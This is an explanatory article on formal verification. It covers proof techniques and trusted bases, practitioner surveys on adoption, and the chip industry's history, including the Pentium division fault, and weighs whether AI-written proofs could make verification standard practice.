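# Why industries adopted formal verification, and whether the same forces could make verified AI output standard practice

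## What formal verification is and what counts as adopting it

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or hardware design meets a written specification. It is one use of formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques for specifying and analysing systems that computer scientists have studied since at least the 1960s. Parts of the aircraft, railway and chip industries rely on it routinely, but most software makers depend on testing and code review instead. AI systems that write both code and proofs could change this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, and de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, both expect AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. De Moura has a stake in its adoption, as he is the chief architect of Lean, one of the main tools for writing proofs.

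### A transfer between two accounts

A specification is a precise statement, in logic or a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Suppose a bank wants its transfers neither to create money nor to destroy it. The specification could read: for every source account, every target account, every set of balances and every amount m, the sum of all balances after the transfer equals the sum before. A programmer writes four lines to carry out the transfer:

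```
a = balance[source]
b = balance[target]
balance[source] = a - m
balance[target] = b + m
```

An obvious test gives Alice and Bob 10 dollars each and moves 5 from Alice to Bob. The balances become 5 and 15, which still add up to 20, so the test passes. It also passes when the transfer is 3 dollars, or when there are a hundred accounts. Each pass shows that the program works in one more case.

A proof deals with all the cases together, by reasoning about symbols. Write B(x) for the balance of account x before the transfer and B′(x) for the balance after it. Then:

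sum of B′ = (sum of B over all other accounts) + (B(source) − m) + (B(target) + m) = sum of B

The −m and the +m cancel. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026), a researcher at IBM, applied this argument to an online bank. ChatGPT drafted the proof, and Farchi checked it by reading it. A proof checker is a program that does this check mechanically, accepting a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions and steps already accepted.

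A proof checker would reject the first equality because it separates the two accounts from the rest. That step is valid only if they are different accounts, and the specification allows a transfer from Alice to Alice. If she has 10 dollars and sends herself 3, the program reads 10 twice, stores 7, then overwrites it with 13, so she gains 3 dollars. Farchi's version of the proof leaves this condition unstated, which is easy for a human reader to miss. Once the programmer adds a line that refuses transfers from an account to itself, the proof holds for every pair of different accounts, every balance and every amount, which no number of tests could cover.

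Huang and Meyer (2022) point out in *A failed proof can yield a useful test* that tests and proofs give opposite kinds of information. A failed test demonstrates a bug, while a passed test shows only that the program works in that one case. A successful proof covers every case, but a failed proof is inconclusive because the fault may lie in the program, the specification or the limits of the proof tool.

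Some faults escape both proof and testing. The specification above covers only the total, so the proof still holds if Alice's balance falls to minus 90, or if she "sends" Bob minus 5 dollars and thereby takes 5 of his. In a real case, Farchi had ChatGPT write the bank's interfaces in a formal notation, and the result omitted the rule that the person making a transfer must own the account it debits. Farchi caught the omission in review. The proof hadn't exposed it because money was still conserved, and tests that only compare totals would also have missed it.

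### The main techniques, from automatic to laborious

Formal verification techniques can be roughly ranked by the strength of their guarantees, and stronger guarantees usually take more work, as Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) observe in *Formal Methods*.

Sound static analysis requires the least work from its users. The analyser reads the program text without running it and computes a set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do, and perhaps some things it cannot. If nothing in that set divides by zero or reads past the end of an array, the program never does so either. If *Astrée*, an analyser that the École normale supérieure in Paris first built in collaboration with Airbus, raises no alarm, it has proved that the program has no run-time errors. The drawback is false alarms, which engineers must examine one by one. The analyser also checks only the properties built into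 it. It could warn that b + m might grow too large for the computer's number format, but it cannot check a claim about a bank's total. Many popular static analysers are not sound, so a program can pass them without alarms and still contain the errors they look for.

In model checking, a person describes a system and a property it should have. The tool then explores every state the described system can reach and, if it finds a violation, returns the steps that led there. *An Example*, from the online TLA+ tutorial Learn TLA+, uses this specification language to model a money transfer between Alice and Bob, who start with 10 dollars each. A transfer of 5 passes, but when the amount can be anything from 1 to 20, the checker tries all twenty and finds that Alice can overdraw. With a balance check added, it finds that the total is short between withdrawal and deposit, so a crash at that moment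 would lose the money. The tutorial then merges the two steps into one and lets two transfers run at the same time, which makes 400 starting states and 2,400 possible behaviours. In some of them Alice overdraws again, because both transfers check her balance before either has taken anything out. Testers have trouble finding bugs like this because they depend on rare timing.

The guarantee covers only amounts up to 20, so a transfer of 4,997 dollars remains unchecked, although Learn TLA+'s *Conceptual Overview* says that in practice most design errors appear in very small cases. The number of states can also outgrow the computer's memory. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) advises users to describe only the logic that matters, so the checker often works on a simplified design, and the code may differ from it.

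SMT-based program verifiers work on the code itself. The programmer gives each routine a contract, made up of a precondition P that must hold when the routine is called and a postcondition Q that must hold when it finishes. Loops need their own annotations. From the routine's body b, the tool computes the weakest precondition, wp(b, Q), which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees b will finish with Q true. To show that P implies wp(b, Q), the tool passes the negation of that claim to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. If no values satisfy the negation, the routine meets its contract. Any values that do satisfy it form a counterexample. For the four-line transfer, the solver could return "source and target are both Alice, m is 3". The fault may lie in the contract rather than the code. In a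 bank-account class that Huang and Meyer use, the contract for a transfer requires the payer's balance to fall and the payee's to rise by the same amount, which no program can achieve when payer and payee are the same account.

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, can express almost any property that mathematics can. A person or an AI system writes the proof as a series of commands, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. De Moura describes a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI agent wrote in Lean together with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original, at any compression level. The best-known full proof of a large program is that of seL4, the core of an operating system. Such proofs can take considerable work. A team at Amazon Web Services proved in Lean that if a checking tool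 accepts an access policy, evaluating the policy will not produce a type error. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that this proof took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days.

### The trusted base

Every proof depends on a trusted base, the parts it assumes are correct: the specification, the model of the machine, the software that runs the program, and the proof checker. In the bank example, the proof treats balances as ordinary whole numbers. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that grows too large can wrap round to a small or negative number. Unless the proof models this wraparound, it assumes that none occurs.

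The trusted base can be small and explicit. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, some 1,200 lines of startup code, and the correct operation of the hardware and of devices that write to memory directly. The developers consider such a list an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code.

Faults do turn up there. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing the AI-written zlib with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. These exposed no memory fault in the proved code, but they did expose one in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code on which every Lean program depends, where a sum wrapped round exactly as in the bank example. They also crashed an archive reader for which nobody had stated any theorems. Checkers have bugs as well. In a release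 note of July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) announced a fix for a kernel flaw that malicious code could use to get a false statement accepted. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and the Lean reference manual recommends checking such proofs with several independently written kernels, though no kernel can check whether the theorem is the one its users wanted.

### Three degrees of adoption

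"We use formal methods" can describe very different commitments. The lightest is to write only specifications. Engineers state precisely what the system must do, may prove something about that statement, and build the product in the usual way. Farchi's bank is an example. Asking for a proof exposed ambiguities in the specification, such as what "amount of money" meant, but Farchi relied on the AI to make the code match the specification and acknowledges that the method doesn't prove the code matches.

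A company goes further when it runs an analyser or verifier on each change in its development pipeline, alongside the tests. Huisman and colleagues recommend starting this way because it adds to a process engineers already follow. They cite Facebook, which ran an analyser called Infer on its mobile apps to catch memory errors and other common bugs. Developers may still treat the tool's findings as advice and ship the code anyway.

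The strictest degree of adoption makes a proof a condition of release. Amazon Web Services does this with Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may access what. The team builds a compact model of Cedar in Lean, proves properties of the model, and publishes no new version unless the model and its proofs are up to date. According to a Cedar design document, proofs "gate the release" of the core components. The proofs are about the model, while the product itself is written in Rust. To check that the two match, the team compares their answers on millions of random inputs every night. A strict release rule can therefore depend partly on testing, and it can apply to a few components of a much larger product.

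### The adoption inequality

Kleppmann gives an economic reason why most makers stop short of all this. Bugs in most systems can be expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and part of the reason may be that the damage falls on users and not on developers. The adoption inequality writes that comparison out term by term. It is this reference's own accounting device and does not come from the literature. A maker adopts verification when

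**s·Δp·L + T + A + V > S + P + M**

with the gains on the left and the costs on the right, all in money over the life of the product except for s and Δp, which are plain fractions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | share of the loss that falls on the maker, between 0 and 1 |
| Δp | cut in the probability of that loss, compared with testing and review alone |
| L | size of the loss if the failure happens |
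| T | testing and review that the proof makes unnecessary |
| A | market access: sales the maker could not make without verification |
| V | value of faster or bolder changes to the product |
| S | cost of writing the specification |
| P | cost of producing the proof |
| M | upkeep: repairing specification and proof as the product changes |

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of s. A failure would cost 50 million dollars, and a proof would cut its probability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, reducing the expected loss by 1 million dollars. Specification, proof and upkeep cost 400,000 dollars, and there are no other gains. A maker that bears the whole loss adopts verification because it saves more than it spends. If customers bear nine tenths of the loss, the maker saves only 100,000 dollars and does not adopt it, although the proof would prevent just as much harm.

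The terms also change together. A weaker specification lowers S and P, but usually also lowers Δp because the proof excludes fewer failures. A mandate, meaning a rule or contract that requires verification or a level of assurance that only verification can reach, acts mainly through A, and can outweigh all the other terms if the product cannot lawfully be sold without meeting it. The terms also depend on the degree of adoption. Writing only specifications adds little beyond S, while requiring proofs before release adds all of P and M and may reduce V if engineers have to wait for the proofs.

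Few makers could fill in the table with real figures. Huisman and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to put concrete numbers on the costs and benefits of formal methods. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one full financial and economic analysis, which covers railway signalling. In most industries the evidence can show which terms are large and whether they favour or discourage adoption, but seldom more.

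## What surveys of practitioners say about adopting and dropping it

Hard figures are scarce, so much of the evidence about motives and obstacles comes from surveys of practitioners. Researchers have run these since the early 1990s, and respondents keep naming the same obstacles: too few trained engineers, awkward tools and no convincing evidence that the effort is worthwhile. The surveys are much less informative about why organisations drop formal methods, because they mostly reached people who still used them.

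### The surveys from 1993 to 2026

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) examined 12 industrial projects, including a nuclear shutdown system, railway signalling in Paris and a range of oscilloscopes. Canada's nuclear regulator helped to pay for the study, which aimed to inform decisions on standards and regulation. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) summarises the survey's conclusions as positive. It reports that formal methods were maturing and had worked on significant systems, though none much larger than 300,000 lines of code, and that support from regulators had given firms an important extra motive to adopt them. It adds that the industry still lacked an accepted way to calculate the costs. A questionnaire study by Austin and Parkin of Britain's National Physical Laboratory,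 also published in 1993, listed the lack of demonstrated cost-effectiveness among the barriers to adoption.

Woodcock and colleagues then collected questionnaires on 54 industrial projects, the largest groups being in transport and finance. In 48 cases someone who had worked on the project supplied the answers. Respondents judged how formal techniques had affected time, cost and quality:

| Effect on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
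|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Cost | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Most respondents could judge only quality, and their judgments were usually impressions. One respondent estimated that formal methods had added 10 per cent to the design effort and presumed large savings in maintenance, but the fault rates used for comparison with conventional software were assumed.

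The cost figures are especially doubtful. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short companion review by the same four researchers, including Bicarregui and Fitzgerald, extended the set to 62 projects. It says that only half of these had reported on cost, with five times as many reductions as increases. The percentages for the first 54 projects correspond to about two reductions and three increases. Even if all eight added projects had reported lower costs, there would be about ten reductions to three increases, well short of five to one. The two accounts are inconsistent, and neither is a safe basis for a claim about cost.

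Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, interviewed 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Eighteen of them (58 per cent) said their organisation had increased its use of formal methods in the previous five years. Eight (26 per cent) saw no change, two (6 per cent) reported a decrease and three were unsure. Some interviewees suggested that customers should require formal methods in new contracts, or that certification authorities should give credit for them.

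Two larger surveys appeared in 2020. For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) advertised an online questionnaire in professional groups and on mailing lists. They received 216 replies, half from people who had used formal methods in engineering practice. Private interest was the strongest motive for using them, and regulators were a minor one. In every field of application, more respondents intended to use formal methods in future than had used them before.

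*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received answers from 130 of the 170 prominent experts invited. About 64 per cent called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, 29 per cent a partial failure, and only 3 per cent an outright success. Most thought the methods were profitable, but only 15 per cent expected an immediate return, while 59 per cent expected one in the medium and long term.

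The 2024 review by ter Beek and colleagues collects industrial applications and testimonies, which they chose from their own experience to support an argument for teaching formal methods to computer science students. It documents uses well beyond safety-critical systems, including cloud security and chip-making machines, but examples chosen this way can't show how common such uses are.

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven engineers at companies that use Verum Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software. Engineers describe each component in Dezyne's own language, a model checker searches the description for faults such as deadlocks, and the tool then generates C or C++ code. All seven saw a definite benefit for time to market. Users reported spending less effort on finding defects, but they found complex algorithms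 hard to express. Five of the seven thought it possible to assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42 per cent of the experts in Garavel and colleagues' survey.

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who prove code correct with proof assistants or SMT-based verifiers. Nine were from industry. In the 29 interviews they analysed, 22 people named the criticality of the software as a key factor in deciding whether proof is worthwhile, and 11 said that verification works only where the requirements are well defined.

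*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 48 specialists in zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic protocols for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Blockchains that handle billions of dollars depend on these proofs, and a coding error can let an attacker forge money. Developers and auditors both named automated formal verification most often as a tool they lacked.

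### Obstacles that lasted and obstacles that changed

The researchers offered different lists of answers, so their rankings are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | Leading obstacles | Place of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues, 2013 | Education (27 responses), tools (20), industrial environment (16) | Last of nine categories (6) |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020 | Scalability, then skills and education | Not on the list; some respondents added "resources" |
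| Garavel and colleagues, 2020 | Untrained engineers (71.5%), limited academic tools (66.9%), poor fit with the design process (66.9%) | "Too costly" came 12th of 17 (26.9%) |
| Brugger and colleagues, 2025 | Expertise (19 of 29), slow tools (16), explaining results to non-experts (15) | 10 of 29 raised costs against benefits |
| Kolozyan and colleagues, 2026 | Effort of getting started (57% of developers, 45% of auditors) | No separate figure |

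Cost ranks surprisingly low, given that the adoption inequality is ultimately about money. But untrained staff, poor tools and a steep learning curve all make specification, proof and upkeep expensive, so respondents may have named the causes of the cost instead of the cost itself. Many of them were engineers or researchers, who feel the difficulty of the work more directly than its price.

In 1993, Craigen and colleagues judged that formal methods tools were neither necessary nor sufficient for success. By 2009, Bicarregui and colleagues found it almost inconceivable that an industrial project would do without them, but users complained that they were fragile and hard to use. Experts in the 2020 survey said these problems persist because universities reward new results and give researchers little credit or funding for maintaining software, while industry needs stable products.

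The lack of evidence has also persisted. In seven responses to the aerospace survey, practitioners said that decision makers don't see the advantage of formal methods over testing, and six of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees described the same difficulty persuading non-experts. Bicarregui and colleagues suggested that advocates should talk less about saving money and more about reducing risk. In the inequality, that means arguing from Δp·L, the expected loss that a proof prevents, instead of promising that S and P will be small.

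Scalability tops Gleirscher and Marmsoler's list but doesn't appear in Austin and Parkin's findings. People who had used formal methods in practice rated it as a tough problem more often than those who had not, so its rise may partly reflect more ambitious projects. Model checking, whose main limit is the number of states, also became much more common. Woodcock and colleagues found it in 3 of 21 projects from the 1990s and 16 of 27 from the following decade. Four of the seven Dezyne users said the tool scaled well because they could split a system into components and check each separately. They still wanted researchers to work on scalability, probably because the splitting takes time.

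Practitioners' opinions on maintenance depend on the technique they use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents considered it the least difficult of the obstacles listed, though users of theorem proving were more worried than users of model checking. Among Brugger and colleagues' interviewees, who mostly write proofs about code, 12 of 29 said maintaining proofs was a problem. One complained that a slight change to a definition could break proofs elsewhere. Verification therefore suits code that rarely changes better than code released weekly.

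AI appears only in the later surveys. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed hoped it would write specifications or proofs. By 2026, more than 80 per cent of Kolozyan and colleagues' respondents were using AI chat tools in their work, but the effort of writing specifications was still one of the main barriers to using advanced verification tools.

The surveys differ on the influence of regulators, which was important in the projects Craigen and colleagues studied but a minor motive for Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents. However, Craigen and colleagues looked at projects, several of them in safety-critical fields, while Gleirscher and Marmsoler's 2020 questionnaire covered individuals' own motives, and 72 per cent of those individuals had used formal methods in an academic role. A company may adopt verification to satisfy a regulator and then assign the work to an engineer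 who enjoys it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler add that standards at the time recommended formal methods but did not require them, even at the highest safety levels, and that a requirement might make regulators a stronger motive.

Garavel and colleagues' questionnaire also drew attention away from governments by leaving them off the list of who could best spread formal methods in industry. The list offered universities, research institutes and three kinds of company, but some experts wrote in governments and certification authorities. Answering another question, one expert said that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development", which amounts to saying that s, the maker's share of the loss, is small.

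### Missing voices and the limits on causal claims

There is little evidence on why practitioners drop formal methods. Two of the 31 aerospace interviewees reported less use, but the published summary does not give their reasons separately. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, people who planned to use formal methods less rated deficient tools as their top obstacle. This is the closest available explanation from people turning away from formal methods, but it concerns personal plans rather than company decisions.

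Three quarters of the respondents surveyed by Bicarregui and colleagues intended to use similar methods again, yet very few published reports describe a second project. Perhaps repeat use isn't considered worth publishing, or perhaps the plans were dropped when the next budget was set. Which explanation is right matters because costs can fall sharply on second use, once a team has learned the method. A company that stops after one attempt pays to learn the method but misses those savings.

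Because of how they recruited respondents, the researchers were unlikely to hear from such companies. Woodcock and colleagues call their sample "highly biased". Davis and colleagues chose people and organisations with a known interest in or experience of formal methods. Garavel and colleagues began with a formal-methods conference's chairs and invited speakers. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 help to develop tools that they use. Verum's management picked the engineers for the Dezyne study, and one of the study's authors works at Verum. Participants also needed at least six months' experience with Dezyne, which excluded anyone who had given it up sooner. Chiari and colleagues call their comparison with the expert survey purely indicative.

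Even an open invitation doesn't solve the problem. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements may have reached 20,000 people, of whom between 1 and 2 per cent replied. Suppose 100 companies try formal methods and 50 are satisfied. If 45 of the satisfied companies answer a survey but only 5 of the others do, 90 per cent of the replies will be favourable. The share of all projects with better quality could therefore be much lower than the 92 per cent reported to Woodcock and colleagues.

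This kind of bias affects some answers more than others. Two thirds of the experts surveyed in 2020 called academic tools limited and poorly maintained, which is credible because advocates have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own tools. They have more reason to blame untrained engineers, which was their most common answer. Only 13 per cent agreed that other approaches to software quality outperform formal methods. Managers who had tried both formal methods and testing, and kept only testing, might have answered differently.

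Better sampling still wouldn't show whether formal methods caused the results practitioners report. *Empirical Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Ferrari, 2022) explains that a survey can cover many people but can't control for the subjectivity of their answers, while a case study is realistic but tied to one organisation. Both usually lack a comparison with what would have happened under conventional methods. Craigen and colleagues had this problem when they studied Praxis, a British software company that had specified most of a 45,000-line toolset formally. The product gave less trouble than usual, but the reason could have been the formal specification, object-oriented programming or a talented team. One of the rare direct comparisons took place at the chip maker Inmos, where a formal and a conventional development of the same unit ran in parallel and the formal one finished at least three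 months sooner.

Correlations within the surveys also don't show what causes what. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that people with more experience of a technique were more likely to plan further use. Using a technique may persuade people to keep using it, but people who dislike it may also stop early and so gain little experience. Likewise, a shortage of trained engineers may keep companies from adopting verification, but low demand from companies may also be why universities train so few.

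The surveys are good evidence of what makes verification hard for people who attempt it, but much weaker evidence of why one industry adopted it and another did not, because the most common complaints come from almost every industry. Aerospace engineers list education and tools as their main obstacles, although parts of their industry use formal verification routinely. Obstacles that adopters and non-adopters share can't by themselves explain why only some industries adopted it. The explanation has to include conditions that vary between industries, such as how much harm a failure does, who bears that harm, and whether a customer or regulator will accept a proof.

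## Errors that cannot be recalled cheaply: the chip industry

The usual explanation for why the chip industry routinely uses formal verification is that its mistakes are expensive to undo. In the adoption inequality, this is Δp·L, the expected loss that a proof prevents.

A chip design becomes expensive to change at tape-out, when its makers send it to a factory for the first samples. The factory prints the circuit onto silicon through a set of masks. Correcting the circuit can mean paying for new masks, waiting for new samples and testing them again, a cycle that engineers call a respin. Intel usually takes 9 to 12 months to get from tape-out to a chip fit for production, according to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009). A new design occupies more than 500 engineers for two to three years.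 If a fault turns up after the chips go on sale, the maker may have to replace them, whereas a software company can often send every customer a correction overnight.

Testing before tape-out is also slow because engineers have to simulate the chip. Full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the finished chip runs at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm does before tape-out adds up to a few minutes of one real chip's running time. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Rare errors can survive such testing, leaving more for a proof to catch, so Δp may be large as well as L.

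### The Pentium division fault

Intel launched the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. Its predecessor, the 486, calculated one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium calculated two, as a single digit chosen from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so the circuit needed only a rough estimate to choose each digit. It looked up the digit in a table of 2,048 cells, using the first few bits of the divisor d and of the partial remainder p, the part still to be divided.

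At each step the circuit subtracts q·d from p, where q is the digit from the table, and multiplies the result by four. The method works as long as p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose p/d is 2.6. If the table gives 2, 0.6 remains, and multiplying by four gives 2.4, which is within the range. If the table gives 0, the next value of p/d is 10.4, and no later digit can bring it back into the range.

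Five cells in the table that should have held 2 held 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is based on an examination of the chip's transistors under a microscope, traces this to a misplaced boundary at the top of the table. Cells beyond the correct boundary are never used, and Intel had left the cells beyond its own boundary at 0. The circuit's fast adder can make p look up to 1/8 smaller than it is, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but they also lowered the top one by mistake. That wrongly put 16 cells beyond the boundary, 11 of which never mattered. Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table, but the pattern of missing cells fits a mathematical mistake better.

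Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, gave a third account, in which engineers shrank the table late in the project and relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this because the table supposedly came from the 486, which had no such table.

Only about one in 9 billion random divisions reached a bad cell, and the error usually appeared in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Random tests were therefore unlikely to find the error, and a tester who believed those cells were unreachable had no reason to write tests for them.

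Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the circuit in new chips. In October a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Intel's support line brushed him off, so he emailed magazines and other contacts, and the story reached the trade press on 7 November. Intel then offered replacements only to customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy. This angered users far more than the fault had. CNN covered the story on 22 November, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, in a recall that cost it $475 million.

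Intel had estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested once every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's estimate, since Nicely seems to have been the only person who noticed the fault in actual use. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the recall rather than from wrong answers. This distinction hardly matters for the adoption inequality, because a maker weighs what it will have to pay, whatever the reason.

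Intel couldn't patch the Pentium because its microcode, the low-level program that controls the processor, was in read-only memory. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load up to 60 replacement microinstructions when the computer started. Intel had added this feature for its own debugging and realised after the recall that it could also correct faults in customers' machines. When a Pentium fault that froze the computer appeared in 1997, an operating system update was enough. Such patches lower L for some faults, but Intel still went on to verify more of each chip.

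### From one unit to a whole component

Kaivola and colleagues at Intel describe how the company's use of formal verification grew. The first concerted effort covered the Pentium Pro's floating-point circuits and was essentially a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, Intel moved formal verification of arithmetic into its product development organisation. The Core 2 team extended it to almost all the circuits that process data in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out computations, and began to cut back testing there.

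For the Core i7, the team went further and made proof the main check on a component with more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions. It used simulation for early checks and a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting scenario they can think of and try to hit each one with random inputs. The work took about twenty person-years, with a team of five to eight people at a time, similar in size to a normal testing team or slightly larger.

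Three bugs in the component reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster of the chip, and full-chip tests caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs that the team hadn't finished in time. This is a good result, but the engineers were reporting on their own work. The other clusters also posed different problems, so the comparison can't show how many bugs testing alone would have missed.

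Their account of the economics explains adoption better. When a company adds proofs to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs first and get most of the credit. Replacing tests piecemeal hardly helps either. Testers run the scenarios they have listed partly in the hope of also reaching ones they haven't thought of, so they still need to cover the parts already proved. T in the inequality, the testing that a proof makes unnecessary, therefore stays close to zero until proofs replace testing for a whole component. Intel needed several processor generations to reach that point.

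AMD, Intel's main rival, also used theorem proving extensively for circuits such as multipliers and dividers. Robert Kurshan, who developed an early model checker at AT&T, writes in Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008) that this use was too narrow and specialised to attract much interest from the companies that sell chip design tools.

### Did one scandal cause adoption?

A popular account credits the Pentium recall with the chip industry's adoption of formal verification. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, writes that Intel's managers said "don't ever let this happen again" and that the company began proving properties of its floating-point unit in 1996. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both at Intel, also date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to the 1994 Pentium fault.

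Intel was interested in model checking before the Pentium went on sale. Kurshan recalls that four Intel designers attended his course in Israel in 1990 and invited him to teach at the company. Engineers there challenged him to verify the P5, the future Pentium. They were worried about its cache protocol, the rules for keeping copies of data consistent, although they had simulated it for 13 months with billions of test inputs and knew of no problems. Kurshan attributes the industry's eventual adoption of the new tools to a gradual rise in the cost of conventional testing, and says no chip maker seriously considered them until that cost exceeded the cost of switching.

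Events after 1994 also suggest that the recall was only part of the cause. Intel decided to let proof replace most testing of the execution cluster more than a decade after the fault, and Kaivola and colleagues say that this decision reflected the success of earlier projects. Adoption was uneven within Intel, even though the recall had cost the whole company money. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that formal verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. Yet in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022), KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues describe a special campaign to spread formal tools in Intel's graphics group and ask why adoption was still low.

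The scandal probably determined where Intel concentrated its effort, since Intel's first large proofs covered the kind of circuit that had failed. But it can't explain why the company was already trying model checking in 1990, or why some of its teams adopted formal verification much later than others.

### Why the tools suited chips

A digital circuit has a fixed number of storage bits, so it has a finite number of states. Intel's main technique, symbolic simulation, takes advantage of this. Engineers run the simulated circuit on variables instead of zeros and ones. When an AND gate receives a and b, the simulator records the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of input values at once. At the end of the instruction, the tool checks that the resulting formulas match the specification for every possible input. Most Core i7 microinstructions needed little more than this. For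 multiplication and division, the formulas become too large, so engineers split the proof into steps. In a divider like the Pentium's, one step would show that every reachable table cell keeps p/d between −8/3 and 8/3.

Arithmetic also came with a specification, the IEEE 754 standard of 1985, which requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last bit. Most later processors follow it, so a team can reuse much of its specification from one chip to the next and spread the cost S over many products. The rest of the execution cluster took more work to specify, because the informal descriptions of Intel's instructions filled two volumes and many internal microinstructions lacked precise documentation.

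Equivalence checking requires even less from its users. Engineers describe a circuit in code and then turn it into gates and transistors. An equivalence checker automatically compares two versions of the circuit and reports any difference in what they compute. The earlier version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, and ordinary design engineers can run the tool themselves. The checker can't find a mistake that both versions share.

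Companies also needed someone to maintain the tools. Between 1987 and 1989, Kurshan and a small AT&T team used his model checker to develop a communications chip in 6 staff-years, against a forecast of 30. The same group declined to use the method on its next project because it couldn't rely on research software that might lose its only maintainer. AT&T's design-tools department wouldn't support the software until 20 development teams asked for it. Commercial vendors could solve this problem by spreading the cost of support over many customers, but their market grew slowly. Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, recalls that he struggled for three years to raise venture capital for Jasper, the company he founded in 1999, and had to finance it by other means. Its model checker later became a leading tool among chip companies.

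### How common formal tools are

Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, surveys chip projects with Wilson Research Group. *Part 11* of Siemens' report on the 2012 survey shows that 19 per cent of projects used formal verification in 2007, 29 per cent in 2010 and about 32 per cent in 2012, although some respondents to the first two surveys may have counted equivalence checking. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that by 2022 engineers were using formal property checking on 35 per cent of designs and automatic formal checks on 32 per cent. Most projects therefore did not use property checking, even in an industry well suited to formal verification. A separate SemiWiki analysis attributes about half of reported formal use to ready-made checks for non-experts.

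The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. The *Executive Findings* of Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that verification of all kinds took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. AI has entered this work quickly. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of participants use it beyond pilot projects, mainly for debugging, generating tests and measuring coverage.

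First-silicon success, the share of custom-chip projects that reach production without a respin, has fallen sharply. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts it at 30 to 33 per cent in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26 per cent in 2018. It then fell to 24 per cent and, in 2024, to 14 per cent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. By 2026 it was 5 per cent, according to Siemens's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. Part of the decline may reflect who answered. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that in 2024 the researchers stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a sample provider, so earlier and later results are not directly comparable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same recruitment method.

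Formal tools may still have prevented many faults, and projects would probably have done worse without them. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when hardware, firmware and power management interact, even if every formal property of a block holds. One of the three bugs that verification missed in the Core i7's execution cluster was of this kind. The cluster correctly followed a protocol it shared with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong type of error signal.

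### A respin against a formal team

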